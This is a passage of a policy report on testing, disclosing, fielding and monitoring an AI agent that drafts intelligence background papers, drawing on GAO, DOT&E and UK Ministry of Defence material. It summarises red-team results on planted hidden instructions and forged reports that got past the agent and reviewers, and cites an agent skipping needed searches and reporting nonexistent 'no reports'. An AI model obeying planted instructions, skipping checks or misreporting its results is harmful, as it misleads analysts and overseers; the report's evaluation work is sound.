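An independent tester needs the drafts themselves so that she can grade them again. With only a spreadsheet, she can confirm that 352 is 88% of 400, but not that the 352 drafts deserved to be accepted. Suppose she regrades a random 50 of them and rejects 5. If the programme was right about the 48 failures, the true acceptance rate is probably nearer 79% than 88%, with a plausible range of about 69% to 85%. She should also run the agent on her own questions, because engineers may have tuned it to the old ones.

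Auditors mostly compare what a programme did with what it said it would do. If the computing bill covers 460 runs and the test report covers 400, an auditor should ask what happened in the other 60. This work often requires security clearance too. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Department of Defense. Unlike most federal agencies, the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

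Legislators should be able to question the testers as well as the people running the programme. Under JSP 936, senior leaders' review of ethical risks assures ministers and, through them, Parliament. If that is the only channel, Parliament hears only from people responsible for the system.

Unlike the other audiences, two allied intelligence services that reach the same judgement may each treat the other's work as independent confirmation. It isn't fully independent if both used agents built on the same model, because both agents could have misread the same report in the same way. Allies should therefore at least tell one another which models they use. They can also share test methods without sharing the questions, and each can apply the methods to its own archive.

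Few members of the public could check the numbers in a summary, but outside statisticians can criticise the method. An official whose job title is listed beside the accepted risk can also expect to answer for it.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy protects the tests as well as the operations. If the agency published its 400 questions, a supplier could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, since developers collect much of their training data from the web. Senior analysts would then have to write a new set. GAO cites White House budget office guidance that agencies should run independent evaluations on data the supplier can't access.

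Publishing failures can be more dangerous. If a foreign army learned that the example agent misses reports that use a unit's other name, it would have a new reason to rename its units. Even a success rate can help an opponent. If a hostile service learned that forged reports got past both the agent and its reviewers in 20% of runs, it might decide that forgery was worth the expense.

Facts that are harmless separately can also be sensitive when combined. The test questions suggest what the agency wants to know, and the list of databases suggests what it can collect.

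These arguments justify withholding particular details. A useful test is whether a detail would let an opponent do something they couldn't do otherwise. Public competitions have repeatedly shown that hidden instructions sometimes work on language models, so any competent opponent already assumes this, but the exact wording that worked on a particular agent is worth protecting. Programmes also have selfish reasons to hide failures, so someone outside the programme should approve each decision to withhold and set a date to reconsider it.

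The agency can also let outsiders confirm that it hasn't changed its secret questions. Before testing, it publishes a hash of the question file, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. Changing one letter of the file would change the hash, and in practice nobody can work out the questions from the hash. A cleared auditor can later recompute the hash to confirm that the programme didn't drop the hardest questions after seeing the results, but this doesn't show that the questions were any good.

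### A public test summary for the example agent

An agency can nearly always release its test methods, sample sizes and broad classes of failure, and say who did the testing and who accepted the remaining risk. A one-page summary for the example agent might read as follows.

| Heading | Summary |
| --- | --- |
| Use | The agent drafts background papers on two regions. It can read databases but can't change them. An analyst reviews every draft. |
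| Approval | Six months. A change of model requires new tests and a new approval. |
| Ordinary questions | Senior analysts accepted the agent's drafts on 352 of 400 past questions (88%). They accepted 194 of 200 (97%) on questions that take an analyst up to two hours, and 29 of 50 (58%) on those that take about two days. |
| Unanswerable questions | The agent stopped or asked for help on 35 of 50. It wrote a draft for the other 15. |
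| Skipped checks | In 35 of the 352 accepted drafts, the agent had skipped a search that the question needed. |
| Refusals | The agent declined 8 of the 400 questions, all on one subject. |
| Hidden instructions | 40 planted documents, five runs on each. In 3 of the 200 runs, a bad draft got past every check. |
| Forged reports | 40 forgeries, five runs on each. Bad drafts got past every check in more than a tenth of runs. We are withholding the exact rate until we have tested a new defence. |
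| Human review | Reviewers accepted 16 of 40 drafts with planted errors and sent back 30 of 200 sound ones. |
| Not tested | Warning of attack, and work with other agents. |
| Testers | The agency's test office, which does not report to the programme. Another agency supplied the red team. The supplier did not see the questions. |
| Remaining risk | The deputy director for analysis accepted it on 3 March. |
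| Withheld | The regions, questions, sources and successful attacks. The inspector general has seen them and confirms that this page is accurate. |

The summary gives counts as well as percentages so that readers can judge how uncertain each figure is. The 58% for two-day questions comes from 50 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 72%.

A programme that wanted to look good could publish only the 88% for ordinary questions and the 1.5% for hidden instructions. Both figures would be accurate, but readers would not learn that reviewers accepted 40% of the drafts with planted errors. The entry on forged reports uses "more than a tenth" because "some" could mean one run or nearly all of them. Even this rough figure could encourage an opponent, so a cautious agency might reasonably give it only to legislators until it has a better defence.

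### What the UK publishes

Under JSP 936, the board of each major defence organisation sends an annual statement of AI ethical assurance to the Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant. Each statement must rest on evidence that an auditor can examine. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public report by the ministry's responsible AI senior officers, pools the findings from 17 organisations.

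Readers can verify very little of that report. The ministry names no AI systems and gives no test results. When it counts organisations, it mostly uses words like "most", "several" and "a minority" instead of numbers. It says more than half have introduced AI ethics guidance and training, which could mean anywhere from 9 to 16 of the 17. The ministry concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but provides no measure of either. The officers do not test or certify AI systems, so their statements are better evidence of procedures than of performance.

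The ministry's admissions are more informative, because it had little to gain by making them. Across the statements, the biggest challenge was a shortage of qualified people, and some organisations said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms with suppliers. The ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations, but the published text doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check whether it has. JSP 936 already requires teams to rate AI projects by ethical risk. The ministry could publish how many projects are at each level, and how many of those independent testers have examined, without revealing much about any one system.

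SSRO, the UK regulator of single-source defence contracts, has a responsible AI officer and a public statement on its use of AI. In it, SSRO promises that staff review all outputs for factual accuracy and tone. If SSRO also published how many errors they find, readers could better judge how well the review works.

Minutes of the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel are public partly because people asked for them. In August 2023, Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that the ministry was refusing to publish them despite repeated calls for openness from independent members. The campaign group obtained papers through a freedom of information request. A month later the ministry told the panel that it wanted to publish minutes proactively (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2023). A House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons was also drawing attention to the panel, so the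 group's request may not have been the main reason. The January 2024 minutes record a call for the ministry to publish as much detail as it can, and by the May 2024 meeting publication was routine.

The minutes let a reader confirm that a concern came up on a particular date. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record the view, from a February 2025 discussion of AI agents, that current benchmarks are not yet effective and that defence needs its own tests of people and machines working together. But they don't attribute this view to anyone, so it could have come from an academic or from the panel member who works for the arms company BAE Systems. In May 2024 officials planned to collect members' conflicts of interest for publication, which would help readers weigh such advice.

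It is harder to tell what the ministry does with the advice. In February 2025 an official planned to present an analysis of the assurance statements at the next meeting. The panel didn't meet again until December. *Laying the Groundwork* had appeared between the two meetings, but the December minutes record no such analysis. Members asked for more frequent meetings. The Ministry of Defence describes the panel as an advisory body without decision-making authority, so the ministry doesn't have to follow its advice.

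### US test reports and audits

The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, must by law give Congress an unclassified report every year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains specific findings on named weapons. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, used it to report that only one of three tests of a new anti-radar missile had succeeded. DOT&E also judged a new jamming system "currently not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because it was unreliable. Outsiders can compare these findings with a manufacturer's claims, or with the next year's results, much more easily than anything in the British report.

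On 30 July 2026 the Department of Defense removed 25 years of weapons testing reports from public view. ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security*, a digest of a Federal News Network story, attributes the removal to a fear that AI could turn the public data into classified intelligence. *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, also a second-hand account, adds that authorised staff with a government access card can still read the reports.

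The fear that harmless facts could become harmful when combined may justify leaving some details out of future reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old ones, because foreign intelligence services have had years to copy them. POGO, a US watchdog group, found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August, though the links had gone, and it now hosts its own copies. The withdrawal mostly affects journalists, researchers and others who are less likely to have saved the reports. Some critics thought the reports had already lost much of their value. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, quotes one of them, Wheeler, as saying that earlier reports gave Congress and the public a sense of which weapons were succeeding or failing, and that this information has mostly gone.

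GAO's audits are better evidence of how agencies behave than of how well their AI performs. In its April 2026 report, GAO lists the 13 AI purchases it studied in depth, explains how it chose them and reprints the agencies' replies. Its staff analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials. Readers can therefore see the evidence behind GAO's findings, but the report contains no independent test results for the AI.

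### A record for software, and one for agents

A published score is of little use if nobody can tell which model version produced it. The Department of Defense's September instruction on software, *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets involved when AI helps build a program.

The record goes into an evidence package and works like a software bill of materials, the list of components that make up a program. If someone discovers that a model tends to write insecure code, the department can look up which programs that model helped write.

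The department's shared software platforms must also produce evidence that covers remaining risks, and officials elsewhere in the department must accept it instead of repeating the assessment. Reusing the evidence saves work, but it could mislead an office that adopts an agent for a new purpose. A warning centre would learn very little from tests of the example agent on background papers. Staff must mark and protect sensitive parts of the evidence, so its main readers will be officials and testers inside the department.

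Read literally, the requirement covers a model that helped write the example agent's code, but not the model that drafts the assessments. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and data, so its record needs to include those too.

| What to record | What a checker could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| The model's supplier, version and installation date | Tell whether the test results apply to the agent now in use |
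| The agent's instructions and tools, with every change | Find the change that altered the agent's searches |
| Each permission, who granted it and when it expires | Compare the agent's access with what the official approved |
| A dated copy of the archive and its search settings | Rerun an old question on the same material |
| Every test run, the limits on steps and cost, and the graders | Notice missing runs or an unfair comparison |
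| Every step of every live run | Trace a bad draft to the step that caused it |
| Who reviewed each draft and which sources they opened | Tell whether anyone checked the citations |
| Later papers and decisions that used the draft | Find everything that a bad draft affected |

The permissions entry follows the department's guidance for software teams, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, which advises teams to define what each agent may do before it acts. The guidance warns that teams are deploying agents faster than governance can keep up.

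The entry on later papers addresses a point from the UK panel's December 2025 meeting, that organisations may need to track how different AI systems have informed many small actions and who checked them. Suppose the office learns that its search tool often timed out during one week in May. The run logs identify 60 drafts that relied on the tool that week, and the record of later use shows that analysts quoted 9 of them in other papers, which may also need correcting. Because the record tracks individual analysts, the office should decide in advance who may read it.

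### Contracts that limit testing, and lessons that agencies don't share

A contract can prevent an agency from testing its AI or sharing the results. GAO describes two cases at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters. One team wanted generative AI to help write plans for reducing hazards, and used an existing contract to save time. That contract didn't let the team require the vendor to test further after the award. Another team used AI to assess damage from aerial images, but couldn't share the outputs with federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights.

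A licence could also forbid an agency from showing test results to an ally, or let a supplier treat a red team's attacks as misuse and close its account. The agency should get written agreement on testing before it signs, because the supplier has less reason to agree once analysts depend on the agent. The agreement should cover who may test the system, whether they may attack it, which logs the supplier must keep and who may see the results.

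The September instruction strengthens the department's position by requiring contracts to give the government access to software metrics and supporting data from contractors and subcontractors. Licence terms must address audit rights. But the instruction also makes "other transactions", which are agreements outside the normal procurement regulations, one of the default approaches on the department's preferred route for acquiring software. GAO has previously found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Standard clauses on testing would help, but in September 2025 the department was still developing a toolkit of them.

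GAO's main finding in April 2026 was that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. They were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. The agencies' policies didn't require them to collect these lessons. Budget office guidance tells agencies to share such knowledge through a repository that GSA runs, which they can't do without recording it first.

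Veterans Affairs, for instance, retired an AI tool for suicide prevention in January 2023 because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, even though the department had several other AI projects on the same problem. At FEMA, staff noticed that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They didn't document this either. FEMA kept the vendor for another year and has since retired the system.

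The Maven programme's first contracts lacked the clear AI requirements that staff needed to hold vendors to account, so staff wrote more specific requirements into later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested the products before committing to a larger purchase. Other agencies could copy both practices, but officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

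GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to collect lessons and submit them to the GSA repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The 13 purchases are too few to show how often lessons go unrecorded, but the policy gap affects each agency as a whole.

Secret programmes can't put everything they learn into a civilian repository, but many of their lessons contain no secrets. A lesson from the example agent might read: "After a timeout, the search tool returned an empty list, and the agent noted that no reports existed." This sentence reveals no source, region or mission, and would help any agency that connects a language model to a database.

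## Deciding when to field, and what to watch afterwards

Test results rarely settle whether to field an agent. If the example agent completes 300 runs without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. Thousands of further tests might take months, during which analysts would have to work without the agent. The approving official therefore has to weigh the risk of fielding it too early against the drawbacks of waiting. Fielding only part of the agent can often reduce both.

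### The argument for speed

Delay carries risk because staff keep using their present methods, which also produce errors. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth makes a broader version of this argument in the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He describes military AI as a race in which staff cannot work with models that are months or years old. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no estimate of either risk.

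The case for fielding AI agents is strongest where present methods are clearly inadequate. Unauthorised drones have been flying over US bases, and a base that waits a year for permission to use a jammer may have little protection in the meantime. Planning is another example. In the Air Force's battle-management experiments, the best AI tool produced viable plans far more often than people did, and much faster. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claims that AI can draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. His figures are an illustration and don't measure how good the reports are.

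A rival's head start matters only if the rival's tools work and its forces use them. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force adopts a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. They still think the department was right to remove many of its old barriers to AI.

Users also find faults that testers miss. Hegseth's strategy relies on this, since it calls for giving operators tools and collecting their feedback within days. Feedback works well for faults that users can see, such as a slow search, but badly for those analysts may never notice, such as the empty rail query behind the 4th Brigade draft.

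### The argument for more testing

Further testing can reveal that a system is far less safe than it seemed. When one model was tested against new hijacking attacks, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. Misplaced trust can also cause harm once a system is in use, as it did in the Patriot incidents of 2003.

Poorly tested tools may also drive users away. Kane and Chaudhry argue, without offering measurements, that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. Experiments that found Israeli military personnel averse to targeting algorithms give this some indirect support. Most of the agents that Pentagon staff have built also seem to go unused on an average day, but that could be because their builders needed them only once. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, a bad first month could delay adoption longer than two more months of testing would.

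The department made a similar argument in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the plan presents trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption.

Which argument should prevail depends mostly on how bad the current method is and whether someone can notice and undo an error in time. A bad judgement in a secret paper may never be discovered, so the example agent needs more testing than a tool that drafts award submissions, even if both use the same model.

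### What the Department of Defense did

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026. It directs the chief digital and AI officer to make arrangements with suppliers so the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this ability a primary criterion for buying models. Read literally, the target doesn't require every office to switch to each new model.

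The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth's list of barriers includes test and evaluation, certification, authorities to operate, hiring and contracting. He said the department now treats such barriers "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Much of the department's guidance on testing AI is policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive it. Michael's office runs the board and, since August 2025, has also overseen the chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on testing AI. One under secretary is therefore responsible for both that guidance and the board that could waive it.

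The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect. Its unclassified text does not include a measure of serious errors. Usage is a poor substitute because it is also high when analysts rely on an agent too much.

The number of models to test has also grown. On 1 May the department went from one to eight suppliers of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

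In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. It has since risen to 45. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) dates the increase to September 2025, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives 45 as the figure for January 2026. GAO's table adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, perhaps because it leaves out two directorates that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies.

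Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November he defended the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Faster fielding can reduce operational risk when troops badly need a weapon, but a fault that testers miss before fielding becomes an operational risk for the people who use the system.

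The office's staff told GAO, which published its findings on 30 June 2026, that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The cuts don't fully explain this, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on the department's fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid some testing.

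GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults reaching troops, but no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office would also find fewer faults. The department gave GAO technical comments and did not immediately answer Breaking Defense's questions. The test office was analysing its workload in response to an inquiry from Congress, but by May 2026 it had not submitted an overdue report on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

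This office oversees weapon systems, so it would probably never have examined the example agent. The cuts matter more for an agent inside a weapon, such as one that sends coordinates straight to a launcher.

GAO's October report covers the staff who help programmes apply the department's AI principles. Their division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. A council where different parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that time.

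GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some teams had not settled this basic question, even though the department's 2021 guidelines encourage real-time monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage. GAO selected these 10, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI, so the answers can't show how common the problem is.

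The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. But officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring. By 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, the department had made neither change, and it did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

### Approving part of a system, or approving it for a time

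An official can approve a system early and still limit the damage if it turns out to be worse than the tests suggested. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Method | Use with the example agent | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by risk level | An office head approves summaries of published news, but only the deputy director approves papers that could inform surveillance | Teams understate the risk to avoid the senior review |
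| Time-limited approval | Permission lapses after six months unless the official renews it on new results | The official renews it without reading the results |
| Staged release | The agent handles a tenth of tasks, then more as results come in | The team chooses the easiest tenth |
| Reuse of test data | A second office accepts the existing permissions tests and tests only its own region | The second office's data differ in a way nobody checked |
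| Recorded waiver | The official postpones a red-team exercise for two months and records the reason | The postponement becomes permanent |

Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, issued in late September 2026 and corrected in November, uses several of these methods. According to an announcement carried by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approving officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. If testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, they must use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Every barrier to approval needs an owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.

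The armed services are not allowed to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule would make sense for an AI agent only if a new model counted as a material change. A jammer may keep the same configuration for years, whereas the example agent could get a new model several times a year. If a team treated the new model as a routine update, the old review would cover an agent that now behaves differently.

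Officials must also give written reasons for refusing a request and record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This makes them consider the harm waiting could do, which is easy to ignore because few people will blame them for it. But the announcement describes no equivalent record for approvals, and an official who has to explain only refusals has a reason to approve. An agency that copies the memorandum should require a short record of approvals as well as refusals, stating what evidence the official had, what remained unknown and who accepted the risk.

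The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive sorts AI uses by risk and lets the chief AI officer waive requirements. MeriTalk reports that the officer must first coordinate with relevant officials and consider the circumstances. The directive prohibits relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of government benefits, but this ban can also be waived. Officials can require staff to end any AI use that breaks the rules.

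The chief AI officer must document the technical and operational reasons for each waiver, so an auditor can later check whether they were sound. Hegseth's strategy does not require this of the Barrier Removal Board. Each waiver should also have an expiry date, because a waiver without one amounts to a change in the rules.

In its civilian guidance on buying AI, the US Department of the Interior (2026) asks teams to identify which of their actions amount to accepting a risk. This is useful because a team can accept a risk without noticing, for instance by leaving a language out of its tests. The Department also suggests exploring bonuses for responsible risk acceptance that speeds up work. Such bonuses should depend on how the system performs a year later, because otherwise they would reward people for signing off quickly.

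Staged release fits GAO's earlier recommendations that the department involve testers in acquisition plans, test iteratively and keep collecting users' views. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which concerned the Navy's agreements with users about feedback.

### A worked release

If an agency offered a version of the example agent to all its staff, they would give it 10,000 tasks a week. At a serious-error rate of 1%, the 95% upper bound, a full release would produce about 600 serious errors in six weeks (60,000 × 0.01). Releasing the agent for only a tenth of tasks while testing continues would reduce that to about 60. The true numbers will probably be lower but could be higher.

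Staff would do the remaining tasks as they do now. If they make a serious error in 0.5% of tasks, the totals for the six weeks are as follows.

| Decision | Serious errors if the agent's rate is 1% | Serious errors if the agent's rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep testing without a release | 300 | 300 |
| Release for a tenth of tasks | 330 | 276 |
| Release for all tasks | 600 | 60 |

Compared with a full release, the staged release avoids 270 errors if the agent is poor, but leads to 216 more if it is good. If staff made serious errors in 2% of tasks, they would make 1,200 in six weeks without the agent, and a full release would be better even at the agent's worst plausible rate. An agency can't tell whether this applies to it unless it has measured its own error rate.

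The agency can expand the release as evidence accumulates. Suppose experienced analysts fully check a random tenth of the agent's work, or 600 tasks in the first six weeks. If they find no serious errors, the agency has 900 clean results, including the original 300, and the upper bound on the serious error rate falls to about 0.33%. It can then give the agent three times as many tasks without raising the plausible number of serious errors above 60.

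| Six-week stage | Clean results at the start | Upper bound | Tasks a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.33% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.11% | 9,000 |

The agent would be handling nearly all the work after 12 weeks. A single serious error among the first 900 results would raise the bound to about 0.5% and limit the second stage to about 1,900 tasks a week. At 10 minutes a task, checking would take 17 hours a week in the first stage and 150 hours a week in the third, which is the work of about four full-time analysts.

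The calculation assumes that the analysts who check the work catch every serious error, that results are independent, and that the original test tasks resemble real ones. It also assumes that the model stays the same, so an agency that adopts every new model within 30 days may have to restart the count before it finishes a stage.

The agency must also decide which tasks make up the first tenth. Choosing them at random gives results that apply to all the work, but starting with the least sensitive tasks limits the harm from each error. A reasonable compromise is to start with a random sample of low-risk tasks. Sensitive tasks then need their own first stage, because good results on news summaries are weak evidence that an agent will handle secret reports well.

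### Watching the agent after fielding

Complete logs are useful only if someone looks at them. Each week, a named member of staff should check a few measures, such as the share of searches that return nothing, blocked actions, refusals, the time taken per run, and drafts that analysts throw away. Suppose the share of the example agent's searches that return nothing is normally 8% but rises to 30% one Tuesday. The cause may be the timeout fault described earlier, and staff can look for it that day, before anyone knows whether a draft was wrong. A rise in discarded drafts may be an early sign that analysts are giving up on the agent.

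If the agent runs normal searches but then makes a bad judgement, the logs won't show it, so people also need to read finished work. Suppose the example agent drafts 100 papers a week, and a senior analyst who did not review them reads a random 10 in full. If a faulty update raises the share of papers with serious errors from 1% to 5%, a month's sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected paper. By then the agent may have written about 20 such papers.

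One error in the sample should prompt staff to read the other 90 papers from the same week. It isn't proof of a change, because there is a 33% chance of finding at least one error in 40 papers even if the rate is still 1%. In the other 90, staff would find another four or five serious errors on average if the rate had risen to 5%, and about one if it had not.

Incident reports can catch faults that the sample misses. Anyone who suspects a serious fault, including a customer, should be able to report it in a few minutes by giving the draft's number and saying what looks wrong. People should also report errors that a reviewer caught in time, because the same fault may get past the next reviewer. Within a day, someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide whether to pause it, then search the logs for other runs with the same fault and warn anyone who used the affected drafts. The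 case should then go into the test set.

A fall in error reports may mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reporting. The sample helps to distinguish the two. If the sample suggests about four serious errors a month and staff report one, about three-quarters are going unreported.

### When to test again

The approval should list which changes to the model, tools, data or mission require new tests, so the team doesn't have to argue about each one under pressure.

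| Change | Example | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The supplier issues a new version, or engineers compress the model to fit a smaller server | Repeat the ordinary questions, the hostile inputs and the test of reviewers |
| Tool | Engineers change how the archive ranks search results | Repeat the integration tests and a sample of whole runs |
| Tool with new powers | The agent gains the ability to send requests to an allied service | Seek a new approval |
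| Data | The foreign army renames its units, or reports start to arrive in another language | Write new questions from recent reports and test the agent on them |
| Mission | An office starts to use background papers for warning of an attack | Stop that use until the agent has passed tests for it and an official has approved it |

Changes of mission are the easiest to miss, because a customer can start to rely on the papers for a different decision without any engineer changing the software. The team should ask customers every few months how they use the papers.

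A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers. To detect this, the office can run the agent on the same 20 questions every night, using a frozen copy of the archive. If the agent starts searching differently or refusing a question it used to answer, the team should ask the supplier what has changed and run the larger tests.

A programme can retest a new model and still meet a 30-day target if it prepares in advance. In the first three days, software runs the new model on the example agent's 400 ordinary and 50 unanswerable questions. Over the next week, senior analysts grade the drafts while the red team writes new attacks. For the following two weeks, the new model drafts answers to real questions, but customers receive only papers based on the old model's drafts. On day 25, if the results are good enough, the office gives the new model a tenth of its tasks.

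At 45 minutes a draft, grading the 400 ordinary questions takes 300 hours, or about a week's work for eight analysts. An office that can't spare them for every release should skip some releases, but not those that fix a serious security weakness.

### When to withdraw the agent

The approval should name the person who can stop the agent and state which results require stopping it. For the example agent, these might be a successful action outside its permissions, a sampled error rate above the agreed limit, or a second serious error from a cause that engineers said they had fixed. Staff should also stop the agent if its logs fail, because they could no longer tell what it was doing.

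The office often doesn't need to stop everything. If the rail database is wrongly returning blank results, the office can disconnect it and have analysts check rail movements by hand. If a new model is at fault, the office can return to the old one, provided it kept a working copy. Before restarting anything, the person who stopped the agent should see evidence that the fault has gone, including results from a test that would have caught it.

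An office may also lose its agent for reasons unrelated to how well the agent performs, as federal agencies that used Claude learned in 2026. The team should rehearse a withdrawal by switching the agent off for a few days and recording which work stops. If analysts can no longer write the papers themselves, the office will be tempted to keep using an agent it knows is faulty.

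## What the evidence says about loss of human skill

Suppose an office switches off the example agent for a week, and its analysts write worse papers than they did before the agent arrived. They may have lost skill, they may have kept it but got used to working less hard, or the newer analysts may never have learned to write a paper unaided. People often call all three "deskilling", but each needs a different kind of study to test it and a different response from the office.

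### Three effects that look alike

| Effect | Example | Study that could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less effort while the AI is in use | An analyst opens four sources for each paper instead of ten | Compare how the same people work with and without the agent |
| Skill loss | An analyst who once searched the archive well by hand no longer can | Test people unaided before they start to use the agent and again months later, alongside similar people who never used it |
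| Failure to acquire a skill | A recruit who has only edited drafts can't plan a search | Assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it |

Testing for skill loss requires a comparison group because other changes can also affect analysts' results. Suppose that in January senior analysts accept 85% of the papers an office writes without the agent. A year later, after the office has used the agent daily for other work, they accept 70% of such papers. If the rate at a similar office without the agent falls from 85% to 80% over the same year, perhaps because customers are asking harder questions, then the agent probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points.

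The timing of the test also matters, because people who do badly an hour after losing the agent may only be out of practice. If they recover after a few days of unaided work, the office has much less to worry about than if they are still struggling a month later.

### Less effort while the AI is in use

In a 2025 survey by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that these answers describe people's experience and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Less effort can also be sensible, for instance on a routine email.

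The phrase "cognitive debt" appears in the title of a 2025 MIT study of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, and military writers have since taken it up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those with small samples, so an agency should wait for larger replications before relying on the MIT result.

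Some experiments measure effort directly instead of asking people about it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when AI was helping them look. In another, physicians became worse at detecting cancer on breast X-rays when they expected AI support. A reviewer who expects the citation check to catch every error may likewise read a draft less closely.

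Aviation has used automation for longer than medicine or intelligence. Fortune (2025) notes earlier evidence of aviation professionals relying on automation too much, at the expense of safety. That evidence concerns what people do while the automation is running. It doesn't establish a loss of skill, because a pilot who trusts an autopilot too much may still be able to fly without it. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test pilots in a simulator with the automation off. They would also need to test manual control separately from mental work such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, since a pilot could lose one and keep the other. Similarly, an analyst could still type queries fluently but no longer notice odd results.

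### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The main evidence that experienced professionals can lose a skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

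In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

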